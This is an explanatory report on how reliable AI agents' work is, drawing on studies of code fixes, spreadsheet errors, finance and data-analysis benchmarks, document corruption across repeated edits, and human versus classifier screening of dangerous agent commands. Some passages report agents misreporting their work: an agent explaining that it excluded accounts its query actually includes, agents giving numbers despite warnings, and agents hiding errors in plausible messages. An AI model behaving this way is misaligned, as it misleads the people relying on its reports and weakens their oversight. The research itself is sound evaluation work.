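Agents have written large amounts of code only since about 2025, so nobody yet knows how many of the defects in it will last five years. Researchers have instead counted how often people or agents repair the code soon after a project accepts it.

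Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared how often merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) from agents and humans needed a fix within 30 days. They used a language model, whose judgements they had checked against human ones, to confirm that later changes were fixes. Of the 2,012 agent requests, 3.7% needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of the 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came in the first week.

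*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans.

Windows of 30 and 180 days are short by the standards of older software. If vulnerabilities in agent code surfaced at the pace that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, only about 2% of those eventually found would be fixed within 30 days and 11% within 180. A higher early repair rate could mean that agents make more mistakes or that their mistakes are found sooner. Earlier discovery is plausible because the agent that made the original change also made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data. An agent still working on a feature may return to it quickly.

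Other analyses suggest instead that agents introduce bugs less often than people do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used SZZ and found a lower share of bug-introducing commits in agents' pull requests than in people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had last changed a file before a human fixed a bug in it. The coding agent Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. But that count includes only fixes by humans, so it misses many of the agents' bugs if agents make most of the fixes to their own work.

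Researchers disagree on how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it for any reason. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that developers don't modify agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that such findings depend heavily on the method. For code by Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 analyses found that it was changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. Developers also rewrite code that works, so how long a line lasts is a poor measure of how long a defect lasts.

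Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) came closer to tracking the defects themselves in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They used static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, to check code before and after about 302,600 commits by AI tools. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track were still in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those over nine months old. These similar shares suggest that developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, although the older commits may come from different projects and tools than the newer ones.

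Liu and colleagues classed 89.3% of these issues as "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain, rather than errors in the program's results. A scanner finds only the patterns it has rules for, so it won't detect a wrong tax rate. In one real error, Devin made a function in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl use a variable that didn't exist. The program would fail only when that function ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error.

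### Where the "100 times" came from

Software engineers have long believed that defects cost far more to fix when they are found late. The best-known evidence comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published figures in 1976 and developed them in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On his chart, an error in a large project's requirements (the description of what the software must do) costs about 100 times as much to fix at delivery as at the start.

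The line for small projects is much flatter. In a 2001 article with Victor Basili, Boehm put the increase at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. People who quote "100 times" as a general rule usually leave this out.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, searched the literature for the claim that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. The original data points are no longer available, and for some it isn't clear whether "cost" means working time or money. They also examined a NASA paper's table that listed nine studies of the effect. Only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the entries were fictitious examples.

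Another widely repeated version, attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", puts the relative cost of fixing an error at 1 during design, 6.5 during implementation, 15 during testing and up to 100 after release. The software developer Laurent Bossavit investigated this source for his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* and traced it to a textbook by Roger Pressman, which cited course notes from 1981. The institute was an internal IBM training programme, and Bossavit found no study behind the numbers. His criticism doesn't apply to the IBM data in Boehm's chart, which came from a published 1976 paper on code inspections.

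Later reports disagree about the size of the increase. Menzies and colleagues report that workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM put it at 137 and 117 times for large projects but supplied no raw data. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice the effort of later changes to the code and tests. At a NASA centre, some noncritical defects took 1.2 hours each to fix early in the project and 1.5 hours late.

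### 171 projects without a steep curve

Menzies and colleagues tested the belief on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their tasks and log every defect, along with the phase in which it arose and the phase in which they removed it. For each review or test, the researchers divided the total working time by the number of defects fixed, so a 60-minute review that removed six defects would count as 10 minutes per defect. That time includes finding the defect and checking the repair.

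The median times, in minutes per defect, barely rose for most kinds of error:

| Where the error arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

A unit test checks one piece of the program, an integration test checks whether the pieces work together, and a system test checks the whole. Only one increase in median time was statistically significant. Errors from the planning phase took 8 minutes each in a requirements review and 24 in a unit test.

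This is good evidence against a universal law of steeply rising repair costs. It's weaker evidence about the projects for which Boehm reported the steepest rise. The median project here lasted 61 days, and the median size, where teams recorded it, was about 4,200 lines of code. The teams also reviewed their work constantly and removed 44% of defects before coding began. (Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes this method, as the paper discloses.)

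Defenders of the curve argue that requirements errors are different because other work builds on them. The software author Steve McConnell pointed out that changing one sentence in a specification can require changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. Suppose a specification says that each customer has one address. Once a team has built billing, delivery and tax calculations on that assumption, it must change all of them to allow a second address.

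The table gives this argument some support, since repair times rose most for requirements errors. At the 90th percentile, they grew from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 in system testing. These increases weren't statistically significant, but repair times varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate effect. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems.

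The data from Menzies and colleagues also stop before delivery, while the popular claim is about bugs found after release. They reply that the older curves already rose 40 to 100 times during development, so a similar rise should have appeared in these projects. That is a fair answer about repair effort, but before delivery no customer is using the program's results, so a defect can't yet have done the damage that also makes late discovery expensive.

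### Repair, harm and clean-up

The argument over Boehm's curve runs together three costs:

- the effort of finding and repairing the fault in the code
- the harm the defect does while people rely on the software
- the effort of undoing that harm afterwards

Menzies and colleagues measured only the first cost, which can stay small for many years. Fixing the Linux bug after 19 years, for example, took one added condition. The other two costs usually depend on how often the faulty code runs before somebody notices.

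A European company might set its prices in euros and bill American customers in dollars. At an exchange rate of $1.10 per euro, an order of €1,100 should produce an invoice for $1,210. If a coding agent changes the billing program so that it divides by the exchange rate instead of multiplying, the customer receives an invoice for $1,000. The figure looks plausible and the program reports no error.

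The company sends 40 such invoices a day. A developer can repair the faulty line, test it and release it in half an hour, at a cost of $50. Staff then need 15 minutes, or $10 of working time, to correct each invoice and explain the change to the customer. Suppose customers pay 90% of the missing money and the company never recovers the rest, an average loss of $21 per invoice. These figures are invented, but they show how the costs grow:

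| | Found after 1 day | Found after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 40 | 1,200 |
| Amount missing from invoices | $8,400 | $252,000 |
| Repairing the code | $50 | $50 |
| Money never recovered | $840 | $25,200 |
| Correcting invoices | $400 | $12,000 |
| Total cost | $1,290 | $37,250 |

The repair costs exactly the same on both dates, yet late discovery costs about 29 times as much. As a formula:

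total cost = repair cost + days undetected × invoices per day × (loss per invoice + correction cost per invoice)

In this example, the total cost is $50 + days × 40 × ($21 + $10), or $50 for the repair plus $1,240 for each day the error goes unnoticed. If an agent had made the repair for free, the 30-day total would have fallen by only $50.

By the same formula, late discovery is cheap when the bug does no harm in the meantime. If the company had no American customers yet, it would send no wrong invoices, and finding the bug after a month would still cost only $50. The same is true of a bug that testers catch before release. Repair costs can therefore stay flat during development even if total costs rise steeply afterwards.

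Real costs don't always rise steadily with delay. A script might correct 1,200 invoices almost as easily as 40, although customers would still have to change their own records. But after the month ends, the company may already have filed a tax return, paid sales commissions and set a budget using the wrong revenue, and each would need its own correction.

The direction of the error also affects how long it stays hidden. If the program had overcharged customers, some would probably have complained within days. Undercharged customers have much less reason to complain, so this bug could easily last longer than a month.

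## Spreadsheet and data-analysis errors, by people and by AI agents

The wrong exchange-rate formula in the invoice example could just as easily occur in a spreadsheet. A software company usually tests a program before release, but an analyst often builds a spreadsheet alone and sends out the result the same day. Researchers have measured for decades how often people make errors in spreadsheets, and their findings provide a baseline for AI agents that now do similar work.

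### How small error rates add up

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has spent much of his career collecting research on spreadsheet errors. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he combined 14 laboratory experiments in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for tasks with known solutions, so the researchers could count every error. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. In four large collections of industrial data, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Panko reports that people make errors about 1% to 5% of the time in most simple but nontrivial mental tasks, such as writing and calculating.

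These rates sound low, but spreadsheet formulas feed into one another. Suppose each of 100 chained formulas has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and any wrong formula spoils the final figure. Then:

chance that the bottom line is right = 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So the final figure is right only 13% of the time. The same sum for other error rates and shorter chains gives these chances of a correct bottom line:

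| Share of formulas wrong | 25 chained formulas | 100 chained formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% |
| 3.9% | 37% | 2% |

Even someone who made a tenth as many errors as the person in the 2% example would get the wrong answer from a 100-formula chain almost one time in five.

Real errors are not fully independent. An analyst who misunderstands depreciation may get every depreciation formula wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer spreadsheets. Still, a calculation that assumes independence comes close to the result of one experiment. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko had 72 business students prepare a bid for building a wall, a task he designed to need no specialist knowledge. They made 0.4 errors per spreadsheet and got 1.7% of cells wrong, which implies about 24 cells per spreadsheet. If the errors were independent, about a third of the spreadsheets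 would contain at least one, and 38% did.

Working spreadsheets seem no better. Specialists, mostly from commercial auditing firms, spent several days on each of the 85 that Panko lists and found errors in 94% of them. These spreadsheets were not a random sample, since a company may choose to audit the ones it worries about. Also, not every error changes a decision. But the auditors probably missed some errors too. Powell (2008) points out that an auditor in the field doesn't know how many errors a spreadsheet contains, so nobody can say what share the audit caught.

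### What inspectors miss

A wrong formula usually returns a number that looks like any other, so someone has to read the formula to find the error. For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83% on average.

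If the three members of a group had missed errors independently, together they would have missed 0.37³, or about 5%. They missed 17%, which suggests that people tend to overlook the same errors. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it would if each missed errors independently.

In the 100-formula chain with a 2% error rate, one such inspector would leave about 0.74% of formulas wrong, which would raise the chance of a correct bottom line from 13% to 48%. A group of three would raise it to 71%. This assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that nobody makes a new mistake while fixing one.

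Some errors are much harder to find than others. Panko describes a 2004 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% found the hardest three, fewer than 60% found even the easiest, and nobody found all 14. Error-checking software tested in the same study caught 27% of the planted errors. Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong cell to look at. In another experiment, 31% of the errors that spreadsheet builders made were omissions.

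Panko argues that finished software is more reliable than spreadsheets because of testing, not because programmers are more careful. Software teams remove roughly 90% of their errors during development, but people rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail, and the builders often see no need to. In one unpublished study, developers told researchers they didn't see how their spreadsheet could contain an error after they had spent "so much time" testing it. When the researchers asked if testing had taken 20% to 40% of their time, a share more typical of software projects, the developers thought the idea was crazy.

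According to Panko, this overconfidence arises because people remember the errors they fixed but have no count of the ones they missed.

### Three errors and what exposed them

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average, and politicians cited the paper to argue for budget cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. He then obtained the economists' working spreadsheet, in which a formula for an average stopped five rows too soon, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

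In April 2013, Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a corrected growth figure of 2.2%. The short formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from Reinhart and Rogoff leaving out some years of data and giving each country equal weight, however many years it had spent in high debt. They accepted the formula error but defended their other choices. The error had lasted about three years, and readers of the published paper couldn't have seen it because the formula was only in the working file.

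The second error took days to find, but it did more immediate harm. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of the daily case figures. Laboratories sent their results as text files, which the agency loaded into an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet. Each test took up several rows, and the process dropped rows over the limit. The published total for 2 October, just under 7,000, looked plausible at a time when cases were rising.

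Staff identified the fault in the loading process that night. With the missing cases added, the total published on 4 October was almost 23,000. People who tested positive had received their results, but their cases hadn't reached contact tracers. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections. Comparing the number of results sent with the number loaded would probably have exposed the loss on the first day.

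The third error happens when Excel turns a gene name into a date, such as SEPT2 into "2-Sep". Barry Zeeberg and colleagues described the problem in 2004, but scientists kept publishing files that contained it. In 2016, Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta used a program to search the supplementary files of papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. About a fifth of the papers with gene lists in Excel had the error. In 2021, Ziemann and others repeated the search on a larger set of papers from 2014 to 2020, and the share was 31%.

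Unlike the wrong growth rate, a date in a list of genes looks wrong to anyone who sees it. But these lists can run to thousands of rows, and the authors and reviewers evidently didn't read every row. Some of the errors had been public for about ten years before the program found them. In 2020, the committee that names human genes stopped relying on scientists to notice the errors and renamed the affected genes, changing SEPT2 to SEPTIN2, for example.

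### Agents in finance workbooks

Researchers now give AI agents the same kind of work. *FINCH* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on FinWorkBench, a set of 172 finance and accounting workflows. Many come from Enron's emails and spreadsheets, which became public after the energy company collapsed. The median workflow covers about 15,000 cells, and most workflows combine several tasks, such as importing figures, calculating returns and drawing a chart.

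Human graders compared each agent's files with the originals and with a reference answer. They passed a workflow only if the agent had followed the instructions without critical errors, omissions or unintended changes. A language model also graded the results:

| Agent | Passed by human graders | Passed by automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 Pro | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 29.1% |
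| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not graded | 43.0% |

The human graders passed 48.6% of GPT 5.1 Pro's single-task workflows, but only 5.6% of those with four or more tasks.

The automatic grader was sometimes too generous. It passed 50 of Sonnet 4.5's workflows, 12 of which the human graders had failed, according to a preprint of the study, *FINCH* (2025). But the human graders also missed some errors that the automatic grader caught, such as an agent replacing a formula with a fixed number. Suppose a formula adds up twelve monthly costs to give $48,000, and the agent replaces it with the number 48,000. The cell looks the same and is still correct, but if someone changes the March figure a few weeks later, the total won't update.

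The graders missed this latent defect even though they had a reference answer open. *MBABench* (2026) reports the same habit in several agents that build spreadsheets. The numbers the agents typed in were usually correct, so checking the numbers wouldn't have revealed the problem.

FinWorkBench's pass rates also combine failures that a user would notice at once with ones that could go unnoticed for months. Dong and colleagues traced 25% of Sonnet 4.5's failures to the code it wrote, which sometimes wouldn't run. Another 35% came from faulty reasoning about formulas and 25% from using the wrong data, both of which can leave a plausible number in the cell. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) describes an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 used the correct formula for book value per share, total equity divided by shares outstanding, but its cell references pointed to the wrong rows.

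### Counting the errors that look normal

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents fail silently by counting wrong results that look normal separately from cases in which the agent delivers nothing. On 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, delivered 405 wrong results without reporting a problem and failed to deliver a result 84 times.

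One task required two top-five rankings side by side. The agent paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a more deceptive example, in which an agent explains that it excluded trial accounts while its database query includes them. A manager who checks only the explanation will find nothing wrong. Silent failures also seem common in other kinds of agent work. *MAESTRO* (2026) tested systems of several agents and classed about 75% of their failures as silent.

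Yan and colleagues built RADAR, which checks an agent's operations against the data it has seen. Suppose a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada". If the agent tries to select rows marked "United States", RADAR rejects the operation and shows the agent the two values that exist. RADAR also blocks the agent from combining two multi-row tables until it specifies how to match their rows, which prevents the 25-row table.

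Using the same language model as DS-STAR, RADAR made 289 silent errors and failed to deliver a result 24 times. It had 71% fewer missing results than DS-STAR but 29% fewer silent errors, so a user who judged the two systems by their visible failures would greatly overestimate the improvement. DS-STAR made about 5 silent errors for every missing result, and RADAR made 12.

RADAR was best at preventing errors in how an agent combines or reshapes data, which fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. An agent can analyse the wrong year's sales without breaking any rule that RADAR tests, and preventing that error requires knowing what the user wanted.

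These benchmarks have answer keys, so they measure how many silent errors agents make but not how long the errors would last in normal use. Data on duration are rare, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) dates the silent failures of a single agent system in daily operation. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest were in the connections between components, where no test ran. Wu considers the most dangerous failures to be those in which the language model turned an error into a fluent and plausible message to the user. The paper is a draft about one system, so the range may not be typical.

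### When the agent gets a warning

In the German track experiment, people who missed a silent drift had responded well to an alert, but AI agents often carry on after one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with tools that sometimes returned wrong data while appearing to succeed. A tool might ignore the date in a request for March orders and return the whole year's orders. When a monitoring program attached a warning to a suspect result, the agents still reported the number in 64.4% of runs.

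Part of the problem was that agents gave a number by default. When agents had been warned, a short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. With the instruction, some models gave no wrong answers, while one was still wrong 59% of the time. The instruction had no effect when agents had no evidence that something was wrong.

Taking the decision away from the agent was more dependable. SilentGuard, a system tested in the same study, checks invariants, which are conditions that correct data must always meet. For example, March can't have more orders than the whole year. The program that runs the agent's tools then decides what to do with a result that fails the check. When a quarter of cases had faults, SilentGuard answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without protection, about 25% of answers were wrong. SilentGuard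 leaves a third of the tasks unanswered, but a person can see which ones.

### Newer models and fair comparisons

GPT 5.1 Pro is now about a year old. A later paper, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), tested 20 model configurations on 70 questions about complete workbooks and data files. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 38.3% of its attempts fully correct, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%. The median was 19.3%.

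The top score almost equals GPT 5.1 Pro's on FinWorkBench, but this doesn't mean that agents have stopped improving. The tasks are different, and professionals wrote these ones around work that AI models had already failed at. On the same questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. (All three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers and so has an interest in tests that models fail.)

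Some of the failures would be hard for a supervisor to notice. One question was which codes a set of medical forms uses to record housebound patients. GPT-6 Astra gave three codes, all correct, but the file contained eight. A supervisor who looked up those three codes would find no error. As with the omissions in Panko's experiments, the supervisor would have to search the whole file to find the other five.

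Scores also depend heavily on the test. The accounting software vendor DualEntry reports 91.1% accuracy for Gemini 4 Argon on its own accounting tasks. By contrast, *MBABench-2.0* (2026) reports that many agents passed none of its tasks, which involve building financial spreadsheets. It also gives partial scores, but an agent that returned the workbook unchanged would score about 50%.

Comparing agents with people is harder still, because researchers usually report human errors per cell and agent errors per task. Suppose each FinWorkBench task took 100 independent steps, and any wrong step caused the task to fail. GPT 5.1 Pro's pass rate of 38.4% would mean it got about 1% of steps wrong, at the low end of Panko's range for people. If each task took 25 steps, the same pass rate would mean an error rate of nearly 4%, about the average for people in his spreadsheet experiments. Nobody has counted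 the steps, so we can't tell from the pass rate whether the agent is more or less accurate than a person.

KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, allows a more direct comparison of people and agents because human experts have also attempted its 104 data-analysis tasks, which cover six fields. The experts scored 0.768 out of 1. RADAR scored 0.723 with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The other agents scored between 0.158 and 0.532 with the same DeepSeek model, so the software around the model made a large difference.

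The experts did better in some fields and RADAR in others. The experts got a perfect score on the biomedical tasks, where RADAR with the DeepSeek model scored 0.667, but RADAR beat them on wildfire data by 0.809 to 0.662. Each field had so few tasks that these differences could easily change with a new set of tasks. The experts' score also doesn't separate confident wrong answers from those given with a doubt or a question, so it's unclear whether a supervisor would have had more warning of their mistakes than of the agents'.

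## Documents that degrade as an AI edits them

The spreadsheet benchmarks grade finished work against a reference answer. But a ledger or contract may go through dozens of edits, and nobody has a reference answer for what it should look like after the twentieth. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the damage from repeated edits without needing one. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and textile patterns.

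### Editing there and back

The three Microsoft researchers paired every edit with its inverse. One of their test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so any change in its content is damage. The researchers can therefore detect damage without working out in advance what the split files should contain.

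The two edits make one round trip. Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips in a row (20 interactions), starting each one from the previous one's output. Other round trips for the ledger convert the amounts to euros and back, or the file to another accounting format and back. Some edits would normally destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, so the instructions tell the model to save that order in a separate file and restore it later.

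The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents. The main document in each set has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model also receives related files that it doesn't need, such as Hack Club's expense policy.

A model that returned the ledger unchanged would get a perfect score. To see how often models avoided the task, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. Models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of them. About one step in six was only a partial attempt. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

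### Comparing the result with the original

The number of changed characters is a poor measure of damage to a document, since changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins a recipe but alters fewer characters than a harmless change to 0.2 kg. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate comparison program for each field. The recipe program compares ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. It ignores the order of the ingredients but penalizes a wrong quantity. The researchers tested these programs by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

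The researchers also tried general methods of comparing versions that would work in any field. The hardest cases were about 4,600 documents that came back within 20% of their original length, so length was little help in judging them. On these, the best general method was to ask GPT 5.4 how closely the two versions matched in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the field-specific scores (1 would mean the same ranking) and accounted for about 22% of the variation in them.

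Methods that compare characters or words tended to penalize harmless changes, while AI judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. So a manager who asks a second AI whether an edited contract still matches the original could easily get false reassurance.

### The scores of 19 models

Every model damaged the documents. These are the average scores of six of them, out of 100:

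| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as 25% of document content, but this is loose because the score depends on how each program weights a document's parts. A 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were missing or wrong.

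The researchers call a model "ready" for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python programming was the only field in which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 qualifying. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in just 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. A company whose agents edit Python reliably therefore can't assume they will handle its earnings statements as reliably.

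The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest was content that was still present but wrong. People are more likely to notice missing content, especially when a lot of it disappears, than a few wrong amounts in a ledger that has the right number of entries. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a loss that the professor could hardly overlook.

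### Whether the damage compounds

Laban and colleagues write that errors compound over long interactions. If damage compounded at a constant rate, as interest does, every round trip would destroy the same fraction of what was left. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% in its first round trip and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.2%, so after ten they would have:

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Claude Opus 4.6: 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

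They actually finished at 80.9 and 73.1, well above 72 and 55. The damage accumulated more slowly over time. Opus lost 20.5 points in the first five round trips and 6.4 in the next five.

In a longer run, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100. It fell about twice as much in the first 20 interactions as in the following 80.

One likely reason for the slowdown is that the benchmark runs out of new edits. Most document sets have fewer than ten, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. When GPT 5.4 made the same edit and its inverse ten times, it finished at 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied, although the two scores were almost equal after the first round trip. If a model drops the notes from a ledger when it splits the file, it can't drop them again when it repeats the split. A real ledger that gets a new kind of request every week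 might keep losing content faster than the benchmark's documents do.

The slowdown could also come from averaging sturdy documents with fragile ones. Suppose half of a company's documents lose 10% of what remains in every round trip, and the other half lose nothing. The average is 95 after one round trip. If it kept falling by 5% per round trip, it would reach 60 after ten, but it falls only to 67 because half the documents never degrade. The fragile documents still lose 10% of what remains each time.

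The pattern of large failures fits both explanations. Round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points caused more than 80% of the damage. Opus had such a failure in the first round trip of 13.7% of its simulations. If that risk had stayed the same, 77% of the simulations would have included at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 49.7% did. Either the repeated edits were safer, or the documents that were going to fail had mostly failed early. The averages don't show how much each contributed.

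Because the damage comes in large, infrequent failures, a short trial can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the first round trip without a large failure in 93.5% of its simulations, but 38.1% had one by the end. A supervisor who checked only the first edit closely would usually have seen good work. Early scores are also a poor way to choose between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, but Kimi was nearly 16 points ahead after 20.

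### Tools that rewrite the whole file

In the main experiment, models had to write out the edited documents in full, which gave them a chance to change any line. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with basic tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python code. With the tools, the models scored about 6 points lower on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3, compared with 71.5 without them.

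Simon Willison questioned this result on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion of the paper *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that reading a file and writing it all out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step!" Many coding agents have a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone, but the tools in this experiment didn't include one. The models could have written Python code to do the same thing, and GPT 5.4 did use code for nearly half of its edits. Still, the experiment is better evidence that basic file tools aren't enough than that tools in general don't help.

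*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a stricter editing system for research papers drafted by AI. The system confines each edit to a short span and keeps the change only if the paper still compiles and passes a check of its numerical evidence. In a test on short articles with prepared faults, it got a perfect score for preserving existing content, while the alternative scored zero. This result is promising for targeted edits, but the test doesn't cover tasks that change the whole document, such as splitting a ledger.

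### What the simulation leaves out

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. It added that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. This is plausible, but the note gives no scores for such systems, and Microsoft sells some of them.

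No person looks at the document between steps in DELEGATE-52. In an office, someone might open the ledger after the third edit and see that a category is missing. The benchmark doesn't record which errors a user would notice, so it can't be used to count the silent ones. Half of its interactions undo the previous edit, which people rarely ask for, and the score combines damage from the edit and the reversal.

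Other simplifications probably make the scores too high. The documents were short, and in a separate test on five fields, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Every instruction was also complete and precise, unlike many requests at work.

The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026, and companies have since released several stronger ones. No independent replication of the experiment or scores for these later models seem to have appeared by early December, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.9 remains the best published result. Current models probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

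### Using a round trip as a check

The same method could help someone check an agent's work when there is no known answer. Before asking an agent to split the ledger, a bookkeeper saves a copy. Afterwards, a new session merges the split files, and a program compares the result with the copy. If the copy has 412 transactions and the merged file has 409, there was an error in the splitting or the merging. The split files may be fine if the error was in the merging, so the bookkeeper still has to find out which step failed.

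This check requires an edit that can be reversed and a program that can parse the file and compare versions of it. Summarizing can't be reversed because nobody can rebuild a 40-page report from a one-page summary.

A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong edit can be reversible. Suppose the exchange rate is $1.10 per euro and the ledger lists a $110 payment, which is €100. If the agent multiplies by the rate instead of dividing, it writes €121. When a new session reverses the calculation by dividing, it gets $110 again. The restored ledger matches the original, even though every euro figure in the converted version was wrong. The check would also miss an amount that was wrong before the first edit. The bookkeeper could find that error only by comparing the ledger with an independent record, such as a bank statement.

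## People checking what an agent has done

The bookkeeper with the split ledger had a program to compare two versions of it. Most agent work has no such comparison, so a person reads the result or approves each step as the agent proposes it. That person sees only text on a screen, with no sign of error as visible as a drifting car.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked its users by default to approve each action before it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people do this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and told them they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

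Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also put the same commands through "auto mode", in which an AI classifier screens each action instead of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
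| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
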